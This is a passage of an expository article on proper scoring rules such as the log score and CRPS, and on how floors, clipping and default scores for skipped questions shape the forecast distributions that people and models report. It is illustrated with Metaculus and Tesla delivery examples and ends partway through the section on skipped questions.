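# How log scores and zero defaults for skipped questions affect the probability distributions that models report

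## Probability distributions as forecasts, and the scores that grade them

A probabilistic forecast of a number is a probability distribution over the values it might take. Central banks publish such forecasts for inflation, and meteorologists for temperature, rainfall and wind. Once the true value is known, a scoring rule gives the distribution a single grade based on that value. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the first of these rules to meteorology, where Brier in 1950 was looking for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not game. Economists have since used scoring rules to draw out people's beliefs, and machine-learning researchers use them to train models. The choice of rule can affect the forecasts, because a person seeking a high score, or a model trained to get one, may report a distribution that is wider or narrower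 than the evidence supports.

### One question, two forecasts

A forecaster can predict a number, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, by reporting a probability distribution over its possible values, called a predictive distribution. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the question *How many vehicle deliveries will Tesla report for Q3 2025?* (2025) had a range from 400,000 to 600,000 cars and let forecasters put probability beyond both ends. For the second quarter of 2026, analysts expected about 405,600 deliveries, made up of 392,625 cars of the company's two main models and 12,978 others, according to Tesla's *Q2 2026 Delivery Consensus* (2026). If two forecasters each centre a normal distribution (the bell curve) on 405,600, one with a standard deviation of 20,000 cars and the other with 40,000, their predictive distributions differ only in width. Most machine-learning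 models for regression output a single best guess, but a model can instead report a distribution by outputting a mean and a standard deviation, as *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression Using Proper Scoring Rules* (Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2025) explains.

Such a distribution can be drawn as a density or as a cumulative curve. The density, f(x), shows how concentrated the probability is around each value x. It peaks at about 0.020 per thousand cars for the narrow forecast and about 0.010 for the wide one, so the narrow forecast gives a probability of roughly 20% to deliveries between 400,000 and 410,000 cars, and the wide one roughly 10%. The cumulative curve, F(x), shows the probability that deliveries are at or below x. It rises from 0 to 1, more steeply for the narrow forecast, and by 450,000 cars it has reached 99% for the narrow forecast and 87% for the wide one.

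Tesla (2026) then reported 480,126 deliveries, far above the centre of both.

### Width, calibration and coverage

Width is how spread out a predictive distribution is, and it can be measured without knowing any outcomes. Forecasters call a narrow distribution sharp. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often outcomes occur, so judging it requires both forecasts and outcomes. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) combines the two into one aim, which is to make distributions as narrow as possible while keeping them calibrated.

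The simplest check on calibration is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside intervals stated at a given probability level. The narrow forecast's central 90% interval runs from about 372,700 to 438,500 cars, and the wide forecast's runs from about 339,800 to 471,400. Tesla's figure lies outside both. A single miss is weak evidence against the wide forecast, since a calibrated 90% interval misses one time in ten. Estimating coverage requires many questions.

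Coverage at one level leaves out a lot, so statisticians also look at the probability integral transform, F(x) evaluated at the outcome. For Tesla's figure it is 0.969 on the wide forecast's curve and 0.9999 on the narrow one's. Over many questions, calibrated forecasts spread these values evenly between 0 and 1, so a tenth of the outcomes land in each tenth of the distribution and a histogram of the values is flat. If the distributions are too narrow, too many outcomes land in the tails and the histogram is U-shaped; if they are too wide, outcomes bunch in the middle and it has a hump. A slope suggests bias. The histogram also shows coverage, because with 20 bars the middle 18 hold the outcomes that fell inside the central 90% intervals.

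A flat histogram doesn't prove that the forecasts are good. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 rounds. In each round, they drew a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster knew μ each time. A "climatological" forecaster reported the same long-run distribution, with mean 0 and variance 2, in every round. Both produced essentially flat histograms, and their 90% intervals covered 90.0% and 90.7% of outcomes, respectively. But the ideal forecaster's intervals were 3.29 units wide on average, while the climatological forecaster's were 4.65. Distinguishing the two requires a measure of width, or a score that depends on both width and calibration.

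### Proper scoring rules

Write S(P, x) for the reward that a forecaster gets for reporting the distribution P when the outcome is x. The rule S is proper if, for every pair of distributions P and Q,

E S(Q, x) ≥ E S(P, x), where x follows Q and E means the expected value.

So a forecaster who believes Q can't expect a better score by reporting anything else. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. For scores that work as penalties, the inequality is reversed.

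Some natural-looking rules fail this test. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of forecasting whether a fair die will land on six, where the grade is the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Reporting the true 17% scores 0.72 on average, but reporting 5% scores 0.80. If the grade is instead the logarithm of that probability, the true 17% scores higher, with an average of −0.45 compared with −0.54 for 5%.

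An improper score can also distort forecasts of continuous quantities, by rewarding distributions that are too narrow. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) took 16,015 cases in which a set of five weather-model runs had predicted air pressure over the Pacific Northwest. They centred a normal distribution on the average of the five runs, set its standard deviation to r times that of the runs, and looked for the r with the best average score. The actual errors were about 1.55 times as large as the spread of the runs, so a sensible r lies above 1. When they used the raw density at the outcome as the score, which is improper, the best r was 0.05, which makes the forecast close to a single spike.

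### The log score, the CRPS, the Brier score and the interval score

The log score is the natural logarithm of the density at the outcome:

log score = ln f(x).

A higher log score is better, and the unit is the nat. For questions with a list of possible answers, such as yes-or-no questions, the probability of the answer that occurred replaces the density. Many statisticians flip the sign and treat the log score as a penalty.

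The Brier score is for yes-or-no questions. With p the stated probability of yes, and y equal to 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no,

Brier score = (p − y)².

Suppose the question had been whether Tesla would deliver more than 450,000 cars. The narrow forecast implies a probability of 1.3% and the wide one 13.3%. The answer was yes, so the narrow forecast gets a Brier score of 0.97 and the wide one gets 0.75, where lower is better.

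The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, repeats this calculation at every possible threshold t and adds up the results:

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1{t ≥ x})² dt.

The term 1{t ≥ x} is a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome, so the CRPS measures the squared gap between the forecast's cumulative curve and that step. Lower is better. The result is in the units of the question, here cars, and for a forecast that puts all its probability on one value the CRPS is just the absolute error. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Gneiting and Raftery have a closed formula. With z = (x − μ)/σ, and with φ and Φ for the density and the cumulative curve of the standard normal distribution,

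CRPS = σ · ( z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ).

The interval score applies when a forecaster states only a central interval from l to u at level 1 − α, so that α is 0.1 for a 90% interval:

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) · (distance by which x falls outside the interval).

Lower scores are better here too. The score is the interval's width plus, for a 90% interval, 20 times the distance by which the interval misses the outcome.

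The table shows how the two car forecasts do on three of these scores, for the actual deliveries and for a hypothetical quarter with 410,000 deliveries. Densities are per thousand cars, and the CRPS and interval score are in thousands of cars.

| Deliveries | Forecast | Log score (higher is better) | CRPS (lower is better) | 90% interval score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 480,126 (actual) | narrow | −10.86 | 63.2 | 898 |
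| 480,126 (actual) | wide | −6.34 | 52.9 | 306 |
| 410,000 (imagined) | narrow | −3.94 | 5.1 | 66 |
| 410,000 (imagined) | wide | −4.61 | 9.5 | 132 |

All three scores favour the wide forecast for the actual quarter and the narrow one for the imagined quarter, but the stakes differ. Under the log score the narrow forecaster loses by 4.5 nats in the bad case and wins by about two-thirds of a nat in the good one. Under the CRPS the loss is about 10,300 cars and the win about 4,500. (The level of a log score depends on the unit. Measured per car instead of per thousand cars, all four log scores would drop by 6.9, though the gaps between them would stay put.)

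The two rules also use different parts of the distribution. The log score depends only on the density at the outcome. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, a guide to the scoringrules software library, calls such rules "local", and apart from rescaled versions, the log score is the only proper local rule. The CRPS depends on the whole curve and rewards probability placed near the outcome. For a lopsided distribution, the two rules therefore give their best scores at different outcomes. In an example from *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules* (Jordan, Krüger and Lerch, 2017), the log score was best when the outcome fell at the distribution's peak, and the CRPS was best when it fell at the median. When a model produces a sample of simulated values rather than a formula, Jordan and colleagues compute the CRPS directly from the sample, but the log score first requires an estimate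 of the density, which can be unreliable in the tails.

Metaculus considered both kinds of rule for its numeric questions. The users it surveyed were fairly evenly split, and it kept the log score.

### Baseline and peer scores

A raw log score of −4.61 means little to most people, so Metaculus rescales it in two ways. The baseline score compares a forecast with a flat one. For a numeric question,

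baseline score = 100 × (ln f(x) − ln b) / 2.

Here Metaculus measures density with the question's range as the unit of length, and b is the density of the flat forecast. If the range is closed at both ends, b is 1. The flat forecast puts 5% of its probability beyond each open end, so b is 0.95 with one open end and 0.9 with two. The company chose the divisor 2 so that numeric and yes-or-no questions would have roughly the same average score. For a yes-or-no question, the formula is 100 × (ln p − ln 0.5) / ln 2, where p is now the probability given to the answer that occurred. A forecast of 80% for yes scores +68 if the answer is yes and −132 if it is no.

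A baseline score of zero therefore means that the forecast did exactly as well as spreading probability evenly. On a question with a range from 300,000 to 500,000 and two open ends, the wide car forecast earns about +39 if Tesla delivers 410,000 cars and about −47 if it delivers 480,126. These figures exclude a small floor that Metaculus adds to every density.

The peer score compares a forecast with the other forecasts on the same question:

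peer score = 100 × (ln f(x) − average of the other forecasters' log scores).

On numeric questions Metaculus seems to halve the peer score as well. The densities it allows run from 0.01 to about 35, which would permit peer scores up to 816, but the best possible score it lists is 408. A forecaster whose log score equals the average of the others' gets a peer score of zero, and the peer scores on each question sum to zero. If the narrow and wide forecasters were the only two entrants and Tesla delivered 410,000 cars, their baseline scores would be about +73 and +39, so both would have beaten a flat guess, but their peer scores would be +34 and −34 because the narrow forecaster did better.

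Both changes of scale keep the score proper on a single question. Waghmare and Ziegel note that multiplying a proper score by a positive constant, or adding a term that depends only on the outcome, doesn't change the best report. The flat forecast's score is such a term, and so are the rivals' scores if the forecaster can't influence what the rivals report. Meteorologists often use skill scores, which also set a reference forecast to zero but divide by a quantity that depends on the outcomes, and Gneiting and Raftery warn that these are generally improper.

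### Training and selection

Training is one way a score can shape the forecasts that models produce. An algorithm changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to improve its average score. For statistical models, Waghmare and Ziegel describe the standard method as choosing, from all the distributions the model can express, the one with the best average score on past data. With the log score, this is maximum likelihood, the most popular way to fit a distribution. If the model can express the true distribution and has unlimited data, every strictly proper rule leads to that distribution, but with limited data, different rules produce different fits. In reinforcement learning, the score serves as a reward, and the algorithm makes answers that earned high rewards more likely.

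Selection leaves each model's weights unchanged and uses the score to decide which finished models win a contest, which ones other developers copy and which ones a company keeps in use. The population of forecasts can still shift. If a contest favours wide distributions, the models that report them stay in use and the others are dropped. For selection, the choice among proper rules matters even with unlimited data, because two proper rules can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters in opposite orders. When Gneiting and Raftery stretched the spread of the weather runs in the air-pressure forecasts, the log score was best at a factor of 2.41 and the CRPS at 1.62. Someone choosing among those forecasts by log score would have kept a much wider one than someone choosing by CRPS.

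Selecting forecasters by score also has problems that have little to do with the formula. Average scores are directly comparable only if the forecasters answered the same questions, since some questions are harder than others. Luck can also outweigh skill. When Metaculus first tried ranking its users by average peer score, the apparent winners had each forecast fewer than five questions.

Three features of grading can therefore affect how wide predictive distributions are and how often they contain the truth, even if the score on each question is proper. First, the log score's penalty has no limit, so an outcome far in the tail of a narrow distribution can lose a forecaster more points than many good forecasts gain. Second, organisers and developers must choose a default score for questions that a forecaster skips or answers unusably. This default is often zero. In the current version of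 Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, for example, a tournament entrant gets 0 for any question left without a forecast. Third, scores are combined into totals, ranks or prizes, and a forecaster who wants to finish first may do best with a different distribution from one who wants the highest expected score.

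## What the log score charges for width and tails, in theory

Under the log score, the narrow car forecast lost far more in Tesla's actual quarter than it would have gained in the imagined one. Even so, a forecaster who can report any distribution and wants the highest expected score has no reason to insure against such losses by reporting a distribution a little wider than they believe.

Suppose the forecaster believes the density q and reports p. By the forecaster's own reckoning, the misreport costs on average

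E[ln q(x) − ln p(x)] = ∫ q(x) ln( q(x) / p(x) ) dx.

Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. It can't be negative, because ln t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t. Setting t = p/q shows that the expected value of ln(p/q) is at most E(p/q) − 1, which equals ∫ p(x) dx − 1 = 0.

The same result follows from considering small changes to the report. Adding a little density at x raises the expected score at the rate q(x)/p(x). For an honest report this ratio is 1 everywhere, so the gain from adding a little density to the tail exactly equals the loss from removing it from the centre. The penalty for a tail outcome has no limit, but the outcome's probability shrinks faster than the penalty grows. An outcome with a probability of 1 in 1,000 adds only 0.007 nats to an honest forecaster's expected penalty.

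Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, point out that this guarantee applies to a forecaster who reports a full and settled belief, which is rare in practice. A model that outputs only a mean and a standard deviation can't report most distributions. A developer choosing between two finished models has to take one of them as it is. In both cases every available forecast is wrong, and the choice of proper score determines which errors are penalized least.

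### The price of a wrong width

Take an outcome that follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and a forecast with the right centre but standard deviation r. If z is the outcome's distance from the centre, the log score is −ln r − z²/(2r²), minus a constant. The average of z² is 1, so the expected score is −ln r − 1/(2r²) minus the constant. At r = 1 it is −1/2 minus the same constant. The difference is what the wrong width costs:

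expected log score lost = ln r + 1/(2r²) − 1/2.

The first term penalises spreading density thinly and the second penalises misses. The total penalty grows only like ln r as r increases, but it grows much faster, like 1/(2r²), as r shrinks towards zero.

For the CRPS it helps to use a second form of the definition, E|X − x| − ½E|X − X′|, where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The mean absolute value of a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation s is s√(2/π). The difference X − x has standard deviation √(1 + r²) and X − X′ has r√2, so

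expected CRPS added = ( √(2(1 + r²)) − r − 1 ) / √π.

| Reported spread divided by true spread | Log score lost (nats) | CRPS added (in true standard deviations) | Coverage of the stated 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6.11 | 0.117 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.046 | 59% |
| 0.8 | 0.058 | 0.006 | 81% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| 1.25 | 0.043 | 0.008 | 96% |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.092 | 99.9% |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.469 | almost 100% |

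The log score penalizes a forecast with half the right width two and a half times as much as a forecast with double the right width. A forecast would need about 3.5 times the right width to score as badly as the one with half. Under the CRPS the asymmetry reverses, and the penalty for double the right width is exactly twice the penalty for half. Under both scores, small errors in width bring small penalties that are nearly equal in either direction.

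Buchweitz and colleagues use a simple argument to prove the general result, which also explains the factor of exactly two. The expected CRPS penalty for a wrong forecast is the squared gap between the forecast's cumulative curve and the true one, summed over all values. Swapping the two curves leaves the penalty unchanged, and stretching both by a factor r multiplies it by r. A forecast that is r times too wide is therefore penalized r times as much as one that is r times too narrow, whatever the shape of the distribution. Under the log score, the shape determines which error is penalized more. The penalty is smaller for the wide error with normal, Laplace, exponential, gamma and Weibull distributions of varying scale, smaller for the narrow error with the inverse gamma, and the same for both with the Cauchy.

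"Too wide by as much" means too wide by the same factor here, and the CRPS result depends on that choice. If the true spread is 1 and two forecasts report 0.5 and 1.5, both are off by 0.5, but the narrow forecast adds more to the expected CRPS (0.046, compared with 0.028 for the wide one) and so scores worse. The CRPS therefore does not reward overconfidence in general.

The pattern also appears in real rankings. Buchweitz and colleagues ranked ten leading entrants in the US Covid-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly predictions of deaths, by log score and by CRPS. The four with the widest forecasts ranked two places higher on average under the log score than under the CRPS, and the four with the narrowest ranked 1.75 places lower. Retail sales forecasts from the M5 Uncertainty Competition showed the same tendency. In a third test, on summer temperature extremes from 30 climate models,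 replacing distributions that were too wide with ones too narrow by the same factor improved the expected CRPS for all 30 models. The opposite replacement improved the expected log score for all 30. These comparisons show which finished forecasts do better under each score, but not whether any forecaster changed a report in response.

The expected loss in log score can also be measured from the histogram of probability integral transforms. Wu and Griffin (2026) state in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* that, for a given true distribution and forecast, this loss equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the transform's distribution from a uniform one. The 0.81 nats lost at half width therefore measure how far the U-shaped histogram is from uniform. Coverage at a single level gives a lower bound on the loss. If stated 90% intervals cover only 59% of outcomes, the forecaster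 loses at least 0.59 ln(0.59/0.9) + 0.41 ln(0.41/0.1), or about 0.33 nats per question.

Average log scores don't show how losses are spread across questions. A half-width forecast scores better than a forecast of the right width on 50% of questions, but never by more than ln 2, or 0.69 nats. When the outcome is three standard deviations from the mean, it scores 12.8 nats worse. A double-width forecast loses to the right-width forecast on 83% of questions, by at most 0.69 nats, and wins on the rest, sometimes by several nats. An overconfident forecaster can therefore easily come out ahead over a short run of questions without surprises.

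The penalty for a large miss depends on the tails of the reported distribution as well as its width. For a normal forecast, the penalty grows with the square of the miss. For a Laplace forecast, whose density falls off exponentially on both sides, it grows in proportion to the miss, and for the heavy-tailed Student's t it grows only with the logarithm of the miss. A forecaster can therefore limit large losses by keeping a narrow centre and mixing in a little of a broad distribution. Suppose the narrow car forecaster had put 95% of the probability on the same normal curve and spread 5% evenly between 300,000 and 500,000 cars. The log score for Tesla's actual quarter would have been −8.22 instead of −10.86. For any other outcome in that range, the mixture would have scored at most −ln 0.95, or 0.05 nats, below the normal curve alone. The mixture improves the expected score only if surprises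 are common enough, and a forecaster who thinks they are already believes something close to the mixture.

### One normal curve for two spreads

Suppose that a quantity is always centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 1 in calm periods and 3 in turbulent ones. The two kinds of period are equally common, and nobody can tell in advance which is coming. The true predictive distribution is an even mixture of two normal curves, with a 90% interval of about ±3.85, and a forecaster who can report that mixture should do so under either score. A model that can output only one normal curve can only approximate the mixture, a problem that statisticians call misspecification.

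With standard deviation s, the expected log score is −ln s − E[x²]/(2s²) minus a constant. Setting the derivative to zero gives s² = E[x²], which is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. The best curve under the log score has the average variance, and its standard deviation is √5, about 2.24. For the CRPS, averaging the formula over the two cases and setting the derivative to zero gives

s/√(1 + s²) + s/√(9 + s²) = √2,

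and the solution is about 1.88. The table shows how often the two curves' central intervals contain the outcome.

| Stated level | Coverage with the best curve under the log score (s = 2.24) | Coverage with the best curve under the CRPS (s = 1.88) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 63% | 56% |
| 90% | 89% | 85% |
| 99% | 97% | 95% |

Both curves are too wide in the middle and too narrow in the tails, so whether a fitted forecast counts as overconfident depends on the interval level. The log score curve's 90% intervals have close to the right coverage only when calm and turbulent periods are averaged together. They contain nearly every outcome in calm periods but 78% of outcomes in turbulent ones, compared with 70% for the CRPS curve.

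Buchweitz and colleagues describe a version of this problem as hedging. Their forecaster knows the spread of past data exactly but suspects that it will change by some factor, as likely up as down. In the example, the past spread would be √3, or about 1.73, because 1 and 3 are each a factor of √3 away. The best single normal curve under the log score is always wider than the past spread, because the average of the possible variances exceeds the past variance. The CRPS also favours a wider curve, even though it penalised narrow forecasts less than the log score did in the earlier comparison. The results are compatible because that comparison fixed the true spread and varied the forecast. Here the forecast is fixed and the true spread may be larger or smaller, and both scores penalise the forecast more when it is larger.

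It is debatable whether this is hedging. A forecaster who suspects a change no longer believes in the old spread, so an honest report would include that suspicion in the distribution. But to do this the forecaster must know how likely each change is, and Buchweitz and colleagues assume that the forecaster doesn't.

Errors in the central estimate have a similar effect. If the estimate is off by b, and outcomes vary around their true mean with variance v, the normal distribution around that estimate with the best expected log score has variance v + b². Its width then reflects the model's error as well as the variation in outcomes. A second model without that error gets a better log score, though both may have described their uncertainty equally well. *Quantification vs. Reduction*, by Kelen, Jung and Benczur, argues that machine-learning research often treats a better log score as evidence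 of better uncertainty estimates, when the model may just have less uncertainty to estimate.

### Spikes and shrinking spreads

The log score has no upper limit either, because a forecaster can make the density as high as they like over a small enough region and still keep the total probability at 1. This matters when some exact values are likely.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that a central bank will leave its interest rate at exactly 4.25%. The forecaster can put 30% of the probability on a narrow interval around 4.25%. Each halving of the interval's width doubles the density there and adds 0.3 × ln 2, or 0.21 nats, to the expected score. The halving can continue indefinitely, so no report is best. This happens because the true belief puts positive probability on a single point and so has no density. Buchweitz and colleagues restrict strict propriety of the log score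 to densities whose own expected penalty is finite, so the propriety theorem doesn't cover this case.

Data like this are common. In *C2FAR*, a paper on forecasting time series with neural networks, Bergsma, Zeyl and colleagues (2023) give the examples of prices quoted to two decimals and cloud-computing loads that are often exactly 0% or 100%. Rescaling doesn't make discrete data continuous, though they have met practitioners who believe it does. They warn against training very flexible density models on such series by maximum likelihood, because training may then adjust the parameters only to build spikes. One remedy is to add random noise to the data, as Friederichs and Thorarinsdottir (2012) did in *Forecast verification for extreme value distributions* with wind gusts that a Dutch station had recorded in whole metres per second. Another is to score the probabilities of bins instead of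 densities. Bergsma and colleagues' model divides the number line into ever finer bins, so it can't build a spike narrower than the finest bin. Metaculus's upper limit on density also limits spikes.

Spikes can also distort a comparison between models. *Holes in Bayesian Statistics* (2020) has an example with a crude radiation test kit that returns 0 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1. The paper gives an average log score of −0.33 for the true model, which assigns exactly those probabilities. A normal curve centred on 0 with standard deviation 0.3 is plainly wrong, but it scores better, with an average of −0.27. The comparison mixes a density with a probability, so it depends on the units. Recording the readings in a unit a thousand times larger would multiply the normal curve's density by a thousand and add 6.9 nats to its score, while the true model's score would not change.

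A related problem affects models that fit their training data too closely. If a model's central estimates miss the training outcomes by a typical distance e, a spread of e gives the best log score on that data. Every tenfold reduction in e adds 2.3 nats. A network large enough to reproduce its training outcomes almost exactly can push both e and the reported spread towards zero. Errors on new data don't shrink in the same way. If they are three times the training errors, the reported spread is a third of what it should be, the model loses 2.9 nats per question, and its 90% intervals cover about 42% of outcomes.

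So the log score can also make forecasts too narrow, if the spread is fitted to the same data that the model has learned to reproduce. The CRPS has the same problem, since its best spread on perfectly fitted data is also zero, but it rewards the last bit of shrinking much less. For a perfectly centred normal forecast, the CRPS is about 0.23 times the standard deviation, so reducing the standard deviation from 0.01 to 0.001 improves the CRPS by only about 0.002, while the log score again improves by 2.3 nats.

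### Floors and clipping

An unlimited penalty is awkward for contest organisers because a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an outcome that then occurs scores minus infinity, and no later success can raise the total. Organisers can fix this in two simple ways, but both change which report maximises a forecaster's expected score.

With a floor, the organiser adds a small constant a to every density, so that the score becomes ln(p(x) + a) and can't fall below ln a. A little extra density at x now raises the expected score at the rate q(x)/(p(x) + a), where q is again the forecaster's belief. At the best report this rate has the same value, call it λ, wherever the forecaster places any density. Where even the first sliver would earn less than λ, the forecaster places none. This gives

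p(x) = max( q(x)/λ − a, 0 ),

with λ chosen to make the total probability 1. For a small floor, λ is just below 1. The best report therefore puts no density wherever the belief's density is below about a, and subtracts roughly a everywhere else. The organiser will add that amount back for free.

The distortion can be very small. Suppose the narrow car forecast answers a question with a range from 300,000 to 500,000 and a density floor of 0.01, measured with the range as the unit of length. This is also the lowest density that Metaculus allows. The best report stops 3.46 standard deviations from the centre, at about 336,300 and 474,900 cars. Its 90% interval is about 1% shorter than the honest one, and its expected gain over an honest report is less than a thousandth of a nat. Tesla's 480,126 deliveries would have landed in the part left empty, where the trimmed report scores −9.90 and the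 honest one −9.58. With a floor ten times as high, the best report stops at 2.74 standard deviations, and its 90% interval is about 6% shorter than the honest one. Some contests build a floor into the way they count simulated outcomes. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024) gives an example from a contest on deaths in armed conflict, in which the scoring method caps the probability that an entrant can give to any one of 11 bins at 1,001 in 1,011.

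Clipping leaves the forecast alone and cuts the score off at a worst value, −c. Suppose the question has a list of bins, and the forecaster believes that one of them has a small probability p. An honest report gets ln p if that bin comes up, so the bin contributes p ln p to the expected score. If the forecaster reports zero instead, the bin contributes −cp. But the freed probability can go to the other bins in proportion, which raises each of their log scores by −ln(1 − p), or about p. Reporting zero is better when

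−cp + p > p ln p, that is, when p < e^(1−c).

The clipped score is thus improper. It reaches its minimum of −c at a probability of e^(−c), but forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting zero for every bin they believe is up to about 2.7 times as likely as that. With c = 4, the score reaches −4 at a probability of 1.8%, but the best report gives zero to every bin below about 5%. For example, a forecaster who believes 4% and 96% on a yes-or-no question has an expected score of −0.168 from reporting those probabilities and −0.160 from reporting 0% and 100%. With c = 10, the threshold is only about 0.012%, but if a question has more than a hundred thin bins in its tails, the bins below the threshold can together hold over 1% of the forecaster's belief.

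A floor and a clip with the same worst score can lead forecasters to empty different bins. With a floor of e^(−c), even a tiny probability placed in a bin raises the score if that bin occurs, so the forecaster gains by assigning zero only to bins they believe are less likely than about e^(−c). With clipping, the first e^(−c) of probability doesn't raise the score, so this threshold is higher by a factor of e.

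A bounded score can still be proper if the organiser applies the limit before calculating the final score. In *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, Bolin and Wallin (2019) start from the distance form of the CRPS, E|X − x| − ½E|X − X′|, and replace every distance greater than some c with c. They prove that the resulting score is proper. But the organiser has to choose c in the units of the question, and a cap suited to uncertain quantities gives no protection on questions where the true spread is small.

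### The case for each score

Supporters of the log score often begin with its locality, meaning that it depends only on the density at the outcome. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, objects that the CRPS is best when the outcome lands at the forecast's median, however little probability the forecaster put there. For example, a forecast might have two equal humps, normal curves with standard deviation 1 centred on −5 and 5. If the outcome is 5, the centre of one hump, the CRPS is 2.62. If it is 0, which the forecaster considered very unlikely, the CRPS is 2.22, and lower is better. The log scores, where higher is better, are −1.61 and −13.42. The CRPS is a strange way to grade this one forecast, but it doesn't encourage a dishonest report, since the forecaster can't choose the outcome. The objection is stronger when people read single scores as a measure of how well someone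 did.

Du adds that the log score can be interpreted directly in bits of information, and that differences between forecasters' scores stay the same under any smooth change of variable. For example, the log score ranks forecasters the same way on each question whether they predict car deliveries or the logarithm of deliveries, while the ranking can change under the CRPS.

The CRPS also gives more weight to uncertain questions. Bolin and Wallin consider two outcomes with true standard deviations of 0.1 and 1. Reporting double the right width adds 0.009 to the expected CRPS on the first and 0.092 on the second, while the expected log score penalty is 0.32 nats on both. If a contest averages the CRPS, a model that is good on the second question will probably win even if it is much worse on the first. This weighting is sometimes desirable, as in Bolin and Wallin's example of forecasting disease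 cases by county, where treating counties equally would give people in small ones more influence. For other cases they propose a scaled CRPS, which divides the typical miss by the forecast's spread and adds a penalty for that spread. It is proper and gives both kinds of question the same weight.

Rare events provide a further argument for the log score. Metaculus says it uses log scores partly because they are more sensitive when probabilities are below 10% or above 90%, and forecasting consequential tail events is one of its main goals. If an event has a true probability of 1% and a forecaster reports 0.1%, the expected log penalty is about 25% higher than for an honest report, while the expected Brier score is less than 1% higher. The CRPS is built from Brier scores, so it is similarly insensitive to errors in small tail probabilities.

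Experts' typical errors also matter to the choice of score. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) examines 6,761 forecasts that 526 experts made about quantities in their own fields. Too many outcomes fell in the lowest and highest percentiles of the experts' distributions, a U-shaped pattern that indicates overconfidence. Where overconfidence is the usual error, a score that heavily penalizes narrow distributions at least penalizes the right thing. Nane and Cooke also find that the CRPS penalizes poor calibration only lightly, because it is insensitive to bias in an expert's central estimates. But they show that a good log score doesn't guarantee calibration either. In their example, one expert's rain forecasts are perfectly calibrated. A second expert gives the same range of probabilities, from 5% to 95%, but it rains on 1% of the days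 given a probability below 50% and on 99% of the others. The second expert is badly calibrated but gets the better average log score, −0.32 against −0.50, because the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones so well.

The main argument for the CRPS is robustness. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) explains that when an outcome is far out in the tail, moving it one unit further adds about one unit to the CRPS. Under the log score, the penalty on a normal forecast grows with the square of the distance. Bolin and Wallin illustrate the effect by comparing two models on two questions. On the first, both models are centred exactly on the outcome, and model A scores 2.3 nats better because its distribution is a tenth as wide as model B's. On the second, both miss by more than five standard deviations, but model B's distribution is slightly wider and closer to the outcome,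 which gives it a 2.4-nat advantage and the better total score. The CRPS also ranks model B first in this example, and Bolin and Wallin don't count either score as robust, since both penalties can grow without limit. The CRPS's advantage also depends on the forecast, because for a Laplace distribution both penalties grow in proportion to the distance.

Outliers also make the log score hard to estimate. Many Bayesian models have no formula for their predictive density, so statisticians estimate it by averaging over simulated parameter values. Gustafsson and Villani (2026) found in *Log predictive density score estimation in the presence of outliers* that the standard estimate can be extremely variable and severely biased when the test data contain outliers, which can lead researchers to pick the wrong model. They get far more stable results by subtracting the log marginal likelihood of the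 training data from that of the full data set.

People may react to the tail penalty too. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) notes that one very bad guess can permanently ruin a log-score total, and speculates that this makes trainees too afraid of confident forecasts. Such caution would depart from what the score rewards in expectation, and the paper offers no data for the effect. Whether such penalties are reasonable is an older dispute. Selten objected in 1998 that they lead forecasters to assign arbitrary tiny probabilities just to avoid an infinite loss, while Benedetti argued in 2010 that they make forecasters think carefully about every possible event. Both have a point, since it takes judgement to tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000, but the whole value of a flood or debt default forecast may lie in that difference.

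The CRPS also rewards near misses. Suppose two forecasters each put 10% on the exact outcome, 485,000 cars. One puts the remaining 90% on 475,000 and the other on 405,000. Their log scores are identical, but the first has a CRPS of 8,100 cars and the second 64,800. Someone planning a factory's output would rather have had the first forecast. The CRPS also accepts any kind of distribution, including ones with lumps of probability at exact values. *Easy Uncertainty Quantification (EasyUQ)* (2022) lists this among the reasons for its popularity. A forecaster who expects an unchanged interest rate can put probability on exactly the current rate instead of approximating it with a narrow spike.

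Multiplying the log score by a weight to focus on one tail, for example by counting only outcomes above 450,000 cars, makes the score improper, as Wu and Griffin note. The forecaster would put all the probability above 450,000, because outcomes below it would carry no penalty. Censored likelihood scores, which Diks and colleagues introduced in 2011, fix this. In the version that scoringrules documents, an outcome inside the region of interest gets the usual log of the density, and an outcome outside it gets the log of the total probability that the forecast put outside. If a quarter had 410,000 deliveries, the narrow and wide car forecasts would score almost the same, −0.01 and −0.14, and their different shapes below 450,000 would not affect the scores. The actual deliveries fall inside the region, so both forecasts would keep their ordinary log scores, and the penalty there would still have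 no limit.

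## What a zero for skipped questions rewards, in theory

The results so far assume that the forecaster answers. Suppose instead that a skipped question earns a default score, d. If the organiser adds up scores across questions, a forecaster can treat each question separately. Someone who believes the distribution Q expects E S(Q, x) from an honest answer and d from a skip, so answering pays only if

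E S(Q, x) > d.

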